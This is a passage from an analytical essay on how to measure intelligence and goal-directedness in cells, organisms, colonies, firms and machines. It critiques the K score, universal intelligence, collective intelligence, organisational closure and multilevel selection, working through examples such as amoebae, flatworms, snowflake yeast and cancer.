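- the constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves
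- an evaluation, which scores states by how good they are for the system
- a horizon, which is how many moves ahead the system looks

The score is

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average effort the system needs to reach the goal, and $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average effort needed by a random walker that chooses among the permitted moves without preference. If a random walker needs 1,000 steps to get through a maze and a mouse needs 10, the mouse scores 2. A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means it needs one-tenth as much effort.

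*Dictyostelium* is a single-celled amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's example, it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths. An amoeba moving at random spreads out at a measured rate $D$ of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so they estimate the blind time as $L^2/D$, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150 to 200, so $K$ is between 2.18 and 2.30.

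They note that another standard formula, $L^2/2D$, would halve the blind time and lower $K$ to between 1.88 and 2.00. The estimate of the journey time affects $K$ more. Elsewhere they say that the cell extends a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each protrusion carries the cell forward by its full length, the journey takes 500 seconds and $K$ falls to about 1.5. But both formulas estimate how long a random walker takes to get that far in any direction. Finding one particular patch would probably take longer, which would raise $K$. The amoeba clearly beats chance, by a factor of tens to hundreds.

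When Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) kept the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in barium chloride, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so the worms had not changed genetically. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 1.98% of the total, were expressed differently in the tolerant heads.

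Chis-Ciure and Levin build the blind search in four steps:

1. Suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about $5.6\times10^{27}$ ways to pick ten.
2. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. Let each one try a new set of ten every time it divides, which takes 30 hours.
3. Trying every set once then takes $5.6\times10^{22}$ rounds, or about $6\times10^{27}$ seconds.
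4. The worm takes 37 days, or $3.2\times10^{6}$ seconds, so $K$ is about 21.

(At one point they describe the saving as ten-billion-fold, but their own figures give about $10^{21}$.)

They call this estimate very conservative. But nobody has measured how many genes the worm has to change, and the score depends heavily on that number. If changing five genes is enough, the same calculation gives a $K$ of 8.6. The estimate also assumes that only one set of ten genes works. If a million sets would work, blind search finishes about a million times sooner and the score drops by 6.

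### What the score depends on

Suppose someone adds a new wing to the mouse's maze, and the mouse never goes in. A random walker gets lost there and needs 100,000 steps to reach the goal. The mouse still needs 10, so its score rises from 2 to 4 although its behaviour hasn't changed. The higher score is fair if the mouse could have entered the wing and had the sense not to, but not if it could never have fitted through the door. The same problem arises with the flatworm, because nobody knows which combinations of genes were available to it.

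Chis-Ciure and Levin say that $K$ automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task because both costs grow with the size of the space, but in the maze only one of them grew. They concede that the score is only as good as the blind search used to calculate it. In their example of a patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons, a random walk could run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice gives a different $K$. They answer that using the measure requires researchers to state such choices openly, which is true and useful but doesn't tell anyone which choice to make.

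They also want to add up scores across the levels of a body to find out how much each level contributes. This works only if the savings multiply, as they state. Suppose a task has two stages, and each takes 100 steps by blind search and 10 steps for the system. If blind search can finish one stage before starting the other, it takes 200 steps in total and the system takes 20, so $K$ is 1, the same as for either stage alone. If blind search has to get both stages right at once, it takes about 10,000 steps and the system still takes 20, so $K$ is 2.7. Adding the scores for the two stages would give 2, which doesn't match either case.

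### A ball rolling downhill

A ball can also beat a random walker. On a slope 100 steps long with a wall at the top, a random walker that starts at the wall needs 100², or 10,000, steps on average to reach the bottom. The ball needs 100, so it scores 2, about the same as the amoeba.

One of the two replies in Chis-Ciure and Levin's framework is that the random walker has to obey the same constraints as the system. A ball at rest on a slope can't roll uphill, so the random walker it is compared with can't either, and the ball's score drops to 0. This reply requires distinguishing what a system can't do from what it merely doesn't do. There is some basis for that distinction in the amoeba, since it crawls in every direction when there is no gradient to follow, but the distinction may be much harder to draw for a tissue.

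The other reply is that intelligence means reaching the goal despite unforeseen obstacles. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) puts systems that only "roll down a hill" on the same spectrum as minds, and suggests basing a formal IQ on the ability to avoid local minima. A ball rolling downhill lacks this ability, so it stops in the first dip. This is the better reply because it calls for testing how a system responds to disturbances, but the formula for $K$ doesn't require such a test.

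A high $K$ excludes only random guessing, so the flatworm's 21 could come from a process about as simple as the ball rolling downhill. Suppose each of the ten genes helps a little by itself, and the tissue keeps any change that helps. In one round of division, 100,000 stem cells are enough to test each of the 2,700 genes individually. Even if the tissue keeps only one helpful change per round, it finishes in ten rounds, or 12.5 days, which is faster than the real worm. Nobody has shown that the genes work this way.

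### Universal intelligence

The choice of problem matters less if we average over all problems, which is what Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's score is

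$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-\ell(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could describe, including ones that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The Kolmogorov complexity $\ell(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The weight $2^{-\ell(\mu)}$, which Orseau and colleagues also give to descriptions, makes simple environments count most.

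Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit one was chess. A chess specialist that earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores $2^{-10}$, about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in each of the other two and nothing at chess scores 0.19. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which action has earned reward after each observation.

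Planning also raises an agent's score. In one of the test environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but $\ell(\mu)$ is the deeper obstacle, because to know that a program is the shortest, we have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running when we check, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop and give the right answer. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so making it a practical test is not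 straightforward. Any real test has to use a finite sample of environments.

The weighting is controversial. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to continue with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

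The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable language. But if chess takes 10 fewer bits to describe in one language than in another, its weight is 1,024 times as large. The evaluator is free to choose the language, just as they are free to choose the blind search in $K$.

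A more basic difficulty with cells and tissues is that an experimenter has no channel for sending a flatworm, for example, arbitrary observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter leave open how well even people would score. They think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### Collective intelligence in human groups

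Groups of people can at least take tests. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor behind this *g*. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called *c*. They gave 192 small groups a range of tasks. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* summarises the results:

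- One factor accounted for about 43–44% of the variation in performance across tasks.
- It correlated with later performance at computer checkers (r = 0.52) and at an architectural design task (r = 0.28).
- It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (r = 0.15).
- Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns more equally in conversation.

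The 43% share corresponds to only modest correlations between tasks. If every pair of five tasks has the same correlation $r$, the largest component accounts for a share $(1+4r)/5$ of the variation. That share is 20% when the tasks are uncorrelated and 43% when the correlation is 0.29. So groups that did well on one task tended to do well on another, but with many exceptions. A common factor can also appear without any general ability. For example, if a few groups make no effort on any task, their uniformly low scores will make scores on all the tasks correlate.

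Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. But Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that includes Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. They reported that it depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

*g versus c* (2021) reviews 19 samples totaling 1,359 groups, but only seven of the samples came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Her network reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. One of the network's successes, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, used new tasks and found that the first factor explained 49% of the variation in face-to-face groups and 41% online. The independent failures could be due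 to different tasks or less practice at running the tests, but the factor still needs more support from outside the network that discovered it.

The main rival explanation is that clever groups simply have clever members. Bates and Gupta reported that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ, whereas Woolley's correlation of 0.15 implies about 2%. *High-performing teams* (2024) notes that if the average explains group IQ best, *c* just reflects the members' individual intelligence. The usual test behind the evidence about emotions asks people to judge feelings from photographs of eyes, and many people score near the top, so it may not separate them well.

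*c* ranks groups by how well they do what an experimenter asks. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) extend Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence to groups that share a goal and act together, and they stress that one has to name the goal before measuring anything. In their example, a researcher who wants to be first author on many papers may do better in a fragmented laboratory than in a cohesive one that shares out the credit. The cohesive laboratory could still have the higher *c*.

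### What the layer below allows

The measures described so far treat a system as a single unit. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) asks how a system's parts limit the whole. Bennett defines intelligence as adapting efficiently, from few examples and with little energy, and describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and organism, or hardware and software. Each layer has a finite *vocabulary*, a set of conditions that it can make true. A *policy* is a set of conditions the layer is committed to, and the policy's *weakness* is the number of ways to add further commitments, including adding none.

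A layer of cells might be able to meet three conditions at once: staying attached, making a certain protein, and dividing. If the cells commit only to staying attached, four options remain: they can also make the protein, divide, do both, or do neither. If they also commit to making the protein, only two options remain.

In Bennett's model, the options that the lower policy leaves open become the vocabulary of the layer above. With $w$ options, the upper layer can form at most $2^w$ combinations. So

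$$\text{utility}+\text{number of correct outputs}\;\le\;2^{w}.$$

Bennett measures adaptability by *utility*, which is the weakness of the weakest policy that does the upper layer's task correctly, minus the number of correct outputs. A policy's weakness cannot exceed the total number of combinations, which proves the theorem. In the example, one extra commitment by the cells lowers the organ's maximum from 16 to 4.

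The theorem follows from the definitions, so its value depends on how well they describe real systems. It assumes that vocabularies are finite and that the upper layer can use only what the lower policy leaves open. It also gives only a ceiling, so a flexible set of cells can still form a useless organ. The ceiling rises very quickly with the number of open options. A lower layer with 100 of them allows about $10^{30}$ combinations above it, more than most tasks could need.

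This weakens Bennett's argument that living things adapt better than current AI because their lower layers adapt too, while computer hardware stays fixed. A fixed layer need not be restrictive, since a general-purpose chip can run an enormous range of programs without changing. Showing that hardware holds AI back would require evidence that present systems are near the limit of what their hardware allows. Bennett describes the paper's examples from armies, economies and drone swarms as aids to intuition, not empirical proof.

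Bennett also rejects Occam's razor as a guide to learning, and prefers the weakest policy that fits the data over the simplest one. In Bennett's earlier experiments, a system that chose the weakest policy outperformed one that chose the simplest by 110–500%. If this result holds more widely, it counts against Legg and Hutter's reason for weighting environments by simplicity. But how weak a policy is depends on the vocabulary used, and anyone modelling a cell or a firm has to choose that vocabulary.

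### Which comparisons hold across levels

A colony and a single ant sit at different levels, but they can face the same problem. If we count success and cost in the same way for both, the cost of blind search cancels out:

$$K_1-K_2=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}.$$

If a lone ant takes 100 minutes to settle on the better of two nests and a colony takes 10, the colony scores one point higher because it is ten times faster. This difference is the same whether blind search would take a thousand minutes or a million. Sasaki and Pratt's comparisons of colonies with lone ants are therefore sound, although they apply only to the tasks tested.

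The amoeba's 2 and the flatworm's 21 come from different problems. The gap between them depends mostly on how someone chose to count gene combinations, so it isn't evidence that the worm is more intelligent. An IQ of 115 and a *c* score one standard deviation above average aren't comparable either. Each gives a position only within its own population, people for IQ and groups for *c*, so the scores don't show whether the group would outperform the person.

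To compare how intelligent two systems are, we have to give both the same task and agree on which resources to count. If one person solves a puzzle in an hour and five people together solve it in 20 minutes, the group is three times as fast. But the group used 100 minutes of work and the individual used 60, so the individual searched more efficiently by that measure.

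## Asking whether a goal comes from self-maintenance or from selection

A system can be very good at reaching a goal that belongs to someone else. A chess program can beat its owner and a thermostat can keep a room at a set temperature, but only the people involved care about the result. Philosophers and biologists have proposed two alternative tests for whether a goal is a system's own. One is whether pursuing the goal keeps the system in existence, and the other is whether natural selection shaped the system to pursue it.

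Both accounts imply a difference in kind somewhere on the scale from thermostats to people. A bacterium and a thermostat may do equally well on a disturbance test, but on either account only the bacterium's goal is its own, and making the thermostat better at controlling temperature wouldn't change that.

### Parts that maintain one another

The self-maintenance account rests on *organisational closure*, the condition in which a system's parts and processes produce and maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make this idea more precise by distinguishing processes from constraints. Processes are the changes in a system as matter and energy flow through it. Constraints act on those processes but stay the same as they act. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. The enzyme eventually breaks down,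 though, and something has to replace it.

A system has closure if its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. In a very simplified cell, a membrane holds the contents together, an enzyme makes new membrane material, and molecular machinery builds the enzyme. The machinery works only inside an intact membrane. All three wear out, and if any one disappears for good, the other two soon follow. The dependence among these constraints forms a closed loop, but the cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste.

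Many loops lack this property. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but the sun and the shape of the land determine where it goes. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call a loop self-determining only if the system's own constraints help specify what happens in it. They identify the system's goal with the conditions of its existence. For example, a heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body maintains the heart, so the heart's past beats helped maintain it.

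Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use the same loop to say what a part is for. The heart's function is to pump, not to make a thumping noise, because only pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart. The body's own organisation also sets the standard by which a heart that stops pumping has failed.

### Three conditions for being an agent

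Closure alone doesn't make a system act. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give three conditions that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient:

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* It regulates this exchange by a norm that it generates itself, so that it can fail by its own standard.

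They apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person during a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten while its mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food that it needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

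Each verdict applies to a single activity. The person with Parkinson's disease is an agent in most of what they do, but the tremor isn't one of their actions.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state. It can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the exchange:

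$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S).$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, $p$, over a limited time $T$. The diver's leg muscles made such a change, from standing on rock to free fall, but the other person's muscles did not.

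Their full definition, which combines the conditions, is that an agent is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, would run down in isolation, and together adjust their exchange with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. The definition doesn't mention life or chemistry. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so it allows for agents above the level of the organism.

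### Why a thermostat would only borrow its goal

The argument that artefacts have no goals of their own starts from what happens when they fail. A cell that fails to take in enough food ceases to exist, whereas a thermostat that fails to keep a room warm is unaffected, and only the people in the room get cold. The standard by which the thermostat failed therefore belongs to those people. Mossio and Bich make the same point with a knife, whose purpose is to cut things for its user, not to keep itself in existence. They call the goals of artefacts extrinsic and those of organisms intrinsic.

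Barandiaran and colleagues also take an argument about boundaries from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A pen, a lamp and a table form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them together. If every agent needed an observer to group its parts, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. The argument shows that at least one kind of system must mark itself off from its surroundings, but not that every agent must. An observer who marks herself off can still group a machine's parts together and find that the machine passes the disturbance test.

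A goal may not be a system's own just because the system would cease to exist if it failed. If an engineer wires a thermostat to burn out when the room gets too cold, failure destroys it, but it seems odd to say that the goal has become the thermostat's own. Defenders of closure can answer that the thermostat still doesn't produce any of the parts that keep it running. A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Mossio and Bich say that researchers disagree about whether such self-organising physical systems constrain themselves even minimally.

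García-Valdecasas (2021) raises this worry in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, arguing that some non-living chemical reactions produce their own catalysts and so meet the criteria of autopoiesis, an earlier theory of self-producing systems, without having goals. García-Valdecasas also argues that closure can't specify norms. This second objection seems too strong when applied to survival, because a process that destroys a cell's organisation is plainly bad for the cell's continuation. It is more convincing against the inference from "the cell will cease to exist" to "the cell ought to do something about it".

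In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) concedes that closure is too narrow a foundation because it concentrates on how a system produces its parts. The revised proposal grounds goals in regulatory control, a living system's ability to adjust its internal workings and behaviour to maintain itself. This fits a bacterium that changes direction when food runs low, even though turning produces no new parts. It also brings the account closer to ordinary feedback, so the account has to rely more on the requirement that the adjustments serve to maintain the system in order to exclude the thermostat.

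### Closure at the collective's own level

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, turn the self-maintenance account into a set of tests. They start from the fact that no living part lasts forever, so each has to be replaced before it stops working, and different parts wear out at different rates. They then distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

- *Autonomy* means regenerating one's own constraints while exchanging matter and energy with the surroundings.
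- *Goal-directedness* means steering towards states that keep this organisation viable.
- *Agency* means adjusting one's exchange with the environment in the light of possible futures, using an internal organisation that the system itself produces and revises.
- *Open-endedness* means changing which variables and actions matter in the first place.

This criterion for "goal-directed" is much stricter than the disturbance test. It excludes thermostats and homing torpedoes, however reliably they correct their errors.

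For collectives the demand is stricter still. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that nobody should infer that a city or a nation is an agent from its complexity, or from the fact that its members interact. The collective has to regenerate constraints at its own scale and have a viability norm of its own, and the agency of its parts must not exhaust the way it senses and acts. Their test for closure has six steps:

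1. State the behaviour to explain, the scale, the period and the proposed boundary.
2. Separate the lasting constraints from the faster processes they channel.
3. Draw a graph of which constraints help to produce, repair or adjust which others, and mark everything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb the constraints one at a time and check whether the behaviour changes as the graph predicts.
5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores or replaces it without help.
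6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and time scales.

They also propose a score for how far a system maintains its own "interpreters", the structures that connect a signal to a response:

$$\mathrm{SCI}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,a_i\,b_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

$W_i$ is how much interpreter $i$ matters to the system's survival. $a_i$ is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter, and $b_i$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise they are 0. For example, an invented firm has three interpreters. A planning team that turns orders into production schedules has a weight of 5, and the firm trains and replaces its members. Accounting software has a weight of 3, and an outside supplier maintains it. A committee has a weight of 2, but disbanding it changes nothing. The firm scores 5/10, or 0.5. The score depends on how someone chooses the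 weights and the system's boundary. If the firm bought its software supplier, it would score 0.8 without any change in how it works. López-Díaz and Gershenson prefer to report the evidence for each constraint separately.

The paper reports no new experiments and describes its measures as preliminary. Its chart of expected results puts a question mark beside multicellular and social collectives for three of the four properties, including closure. It is more definite that a trained language model considered alone lacks closure, because the model doesn't make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or its standards of success. But the paper treats closure as independent of material, so a machine could in principle have it.

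### A firm, a colony and a self-repairing machine

An ant colony does well on these tests. Foragers feed the larvae, the larvae become workers, and workers tend the queen, whose eggs keep the cycle going. When foragers disappear, workers from other jobs often replace them, so the colony passes the regeneration step for that role. Many ant colonies can't replace a lost queen, though, and slowly die out, whereas honeybees can raise a new one from a young larva. Ant workers still depend on the colony, and one cut off from it usually doesn't live long. By this account, finding a nest and collecting food are therefore the colony's own goals.

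A firm is a harder case because it doesn't make its members. An accountant who leaves goes on living, so people are not parts that would run down without the firm. Roles and routines fit that description better. The job of approving invoices disappears if nobody hires, trains and pays someone to do it, and their pay comes from the sales that other roles produce. If a firm rebuilds a lost purchasing department from its own resources, that is evidence for closure, but if the parent company rebuilds it, we should look for closure in the parent. Courts and banks also hold the firm together from outside, as the walls of a container hold a gas.

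Even a firm that passes this test may have goals that aren't its own. Suppose it could survive indefinitely on a return of 3%, but its shareholders insist on 10%. Staying solvent would be the firm's own goal, but earning the other seven percentage points would be the shareholders'. A clearer case is a company that a studio sets up to make a single film and then dissolves. The company stops existing once it finishes the film, so by this account making the film is the studio's goal.

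A delivery robot that recharges itself and replaces its worn parts from a store of spares would pass a disturbance test for staying in working order. But a factory makes the spares, and the robot stops when they run out, so it fails at the regeneration step. We could enlarge the system to include the factory. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a factory can build robots without being autonomous, because autonomy requires the whole arrangement to renew the constraints it depends on. If robots mined the materials, ran the factory and built one another, that larger system could have closure. Its upkeep would then be its own goal, but delivering parcels would still be the customers' goal unless delivery fees paid for the upkeep.

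In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) says that machines of this kind could be dangerous well before they were very intelligent, just as invasive species are dangerous without being so. Hossaini's proposed precautions include engineering standards against machines that harvest energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to detect them. Energy use is easy to measure, but a machine can harvest energy without replacing any of its parts, as a solar-powered calculator does. A standard that checked whether machines could make their own replacement parts would be closer to the theory.

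### Goals that selection explains

Spawning in Pacific salmon is hard to explain as self-maintenance. The fish stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Spawning looks as much like a salmon's own goal as anything could, but it contributes to the salmon's death. Natural selection explains it easily, because salmon that behaved this way left more descendants than salmon that didn't.

Mossio and Bich describe a loop in the selection account too. A trait exists today partly because of what earlier copies of it did, so the loop runs through a lineage rather than a single organism. They object that selection presupposes organisms that can already survive and reproduce, and that a history of selection leaves out what a living organism is doing now. The first objection shows that something has to maintain itself before selection can begin, but not that every later goal must be self-maintenance, and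 the salmon suggests that some goals are not.

To apply the account to a collective, we need selection among collectives. Collectives have to differ from one another, the differences have to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and new collectives have to resemble the ones they came from. There must also be little conflict among the members of each collective. Otherwise selection among the members may favour those that do well at the collective's expense, and what looks like the collective's goal may be a temporary compromise among its members.

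### Dividing selection between levels

The geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates selection among collectives from selection within them. Let $p_k$ be the share of cooperators in colony $k$ and $W_k$ the average number of offspring its members have. For colonies of equal size, the change in the overall share of cooperators is

$$\Delta\bar p=\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k,p_k)}{\bar W}}_{\text{between colonies}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}(W_k\,\Delta p_k)}{\bar W}}_{\text{within colonies}}.$$

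The covariance is positive if colonies with more cooperators also have more offspring. The second term is the average change in the share of cooperators inside a colony, with more weight on colonies that grow faster.

In a simple example, two colonies have 100 members each. Everyone has more offspring when living with more cooperators, but cooperating reduces a member's own offspring by 0.2. If a fraction $p$ of a colony cooperates, each defector in it has $1+2p$ offspring and each cooperator has $0.8+2p$.

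| | Colony A | Colony B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 |
| New share of cooperators | 78.7% | 17.6% |

The share of cooperators falls within both colonies but rises overall from 50% to 56.8%. Colony A averages 2.44 offspring per member and colony B averages 1.36, for an overall average of 1.9. Colony A is 0.54 above that average and 0.3 above the average share of cooperators, and colony B is below both by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.162, so the between-colony term is 0.162/1.9 = +0.085. Inside colony A, the share of cooperators falls by 0.0131, and 2.44 × −0.0131 = −0.032. The product is the same for colony B, so the within-colony term is −0.032/1.9 = −0.017. The two terms add up to a net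 change of +0.068.

This won't continue if the colonies stay separate. After enough generations, nearly everyone descends from colony A, so colonies differ little and the outcome depends on the losses inside colony A. Cooperation needs something that keeps colonies different from one another and members of the same colony alike. Starting each colony from a single founder does both. If half the colonies contain only cooperators and half only defectors, with the same offspring numbers as before, the within-colony term is zero and the between-colony term is +0.237. Most animals begin as a single cell, which similarly limits conflict among their cells.

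The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the cause of the difference. Suppose cooperation has no effect, but the cooperators happen to carry a gene that raises their own offspring from one to two. If they make up 80% of one colony and 20% of the other, the between-colony term is +0.06, even though an individual's colony has no effect on how many offspring it has. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such results cross-level by-products. To show that selection acts on collectives, a researcher also has to show that a member's success depends on which collective it is in.

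### When the collective's fitness comes apart from its members'

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod calls the later stage of this process *fitness decoupling*. At first a group does well simply because its cells do well. Once the cells specialise, the group can do well even though most of them can no longer reproduce alone.

A version of Michod's arithmetic shows how a group's fitness can rise while its members lose the fitness they would have alone. Each cell has a score for survival and a score for reproduction, and its fitness alone is the product of the two. Two generalists that score 0.4 on both have a fitness of 0.16 each. Members of a group can share the work, so the group's fitness is its average survival score times its average reproduction score, which is also 0.16 for the two generalists. If two specialists replace them, one scoring 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction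 and the other the reverse, each has a fitness of 0 alone, but the group averages 0.5 on both and has a fitness of 0.25.

The green alga *Volvox carteri* has this arrangement. It consists of about 2,000 small cells that swim and don't normally reproduce, and up to 16 large cells that do reproduce. The philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat has objected that "decoupling" is misleading, because it compares a group's actual success with how cells would do in circumstances they never meet. If we count a cell's descendants over the group's whole life cycle, its success and the group's can't differ. That seems right as a way of measuring success. But we can still learn from the comparison that the cells now depend on the group, which is what matters for whether the group's goals are its own.

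### Yeast that became multicellular

William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) watched the early stages of multicellularity evolve in baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the yeast settle in a tube and moved only what had reached the bottom into fresh liquid, which favored clumps because they sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, branching clusters that the team called snowflake yeast had taken over all ten populations.

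The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so the cells in a cluster are close relatives and have little to compete over. When a branch breaks off, it starts a new cluster, which has to grow before it can split. Selection could therefore act on whole clusters. The team also saw more cells dying in the larger clusters and suggested that dead cells act as breaking points, so their deaths would help the cluster multiply. Later work from the same research programme found that crowding inside a cluster can also strain the branches enough to break them, which makes it less certain that cell death plays this role.

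In a longer experiment, Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues (2023) continued this selection for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. Lines that grew without using oxygen evolved clusters big enough to see with the naked eye, about 20,000 times as large as the early ones and about 10,000 times as tough.

These results are good evidence that selection can quickly produce traits of a collective, but much weaker evidence that the collective has a goal. A large cluster sinks to the bottom of the tube without having to steer there. To test for a goal, an experimenter would have to disturb the clusters, for instance by trimming them, and see whether they compensated in a way that ordinary cell growth doesn't explain.

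Ratcliff's team chose to favor yeast clusters that sank. If this kind of selection gives the clusters goals of their own, then a market that keeps the thermostat designs people like and drops the others might also give thermostats goals of their own. A defender of the selection account could require the selected things to reproduce themselves, as yeast does and thermostats don't. But then the selection account would again rely partly on the self-maintenance account to separate own goals from borrowed ones.

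### Cancer as an escape from the collective

A body suppresses most conflict among its cells, though never all of it, by starting from one cell and restricting reproduction to a few cells. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant that divides faster increases its share of the body. This is the negative within-colony term of Price's equation. The body then becomes less likely to survive. A tumour's gains normally end when its host dies, but a few tumours have escaped that limit. One has passed from dog to dog during mating for thousands of years and now lives much like a parasite.

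If selection among bodies favours suppressing such cells, large and long-lived animals should have stronger defences, because they have more cells that can go wrong. Elephants fit this prediction. They die of cancer less often than their size would suggest, and they have about 20 copies (most of them altered) of a gene that helps stop or kill damaged cells, whereas people have one. A single comparison can't establish the cause.

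This reading differs from Levin's, in which tumour cells' goals shrink after the cells lose contact with their neighbours. Selection inside the body takes many cell generations, during which mutations that help a tumour should accumulate. Loss of contact could change a cell at once, without any mutation. Both could happen in the same tumour. The frog tadpole experiments on cell voltage are mainly relevant to Levin's explanation.

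### Where the two accounts fall short

Selection on firms and states as wholes is weak. Firms go bankrupt, but apart from some franchises and spin-offs, they rarely have offspring that inherit their organisation, and employees carry routines from one firm to another. Selection on states is even weaker because there are so few of them. The United Nations has 193 members, so even if a tenth of them collapsed every century, that would be only about 19 collapses. Meanwhile, citizens and officials pursue their own careers within each state. If a state defends its borders, its members' plans are a more likely explanation than a history of selection among states.

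The selection account has trouble with newly made organisms. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a man. The copy would look for food and shelter as the original did, but its heart would have no history of selection, so on the selection account it would have no function. On the self-maintenance account the heart does have a function, because function depends only on what the copy's parts now do for one another. Xenobots come close to being a real example, since selection never shaped their bodies.

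Both accounts may explain how a goal arose without identifying what the system is pursuing now. People evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and many now pursue it past the point where it helps them survive or have children. Julius Adler (1969) found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, as long as they fit its receptors. Self-maintenance and selection both explain why the bacterium has those receptors, but it would be wrong to predict from either that it would ignore a useless chemical. A disturbance test would show what it is tracking. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing for their table a bacterium whose movements depend on its metabolism.

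So we can't infer a collective's present goal from its origins. An investigator who finds that a firm would fail without profit still has to check whether it is pursuing profit. A firm can also drift away from pursuing profit, for example when its managers start to care more about the size of their departments than about profit, and it may take years to fail.

### Degrees of closure and of selection

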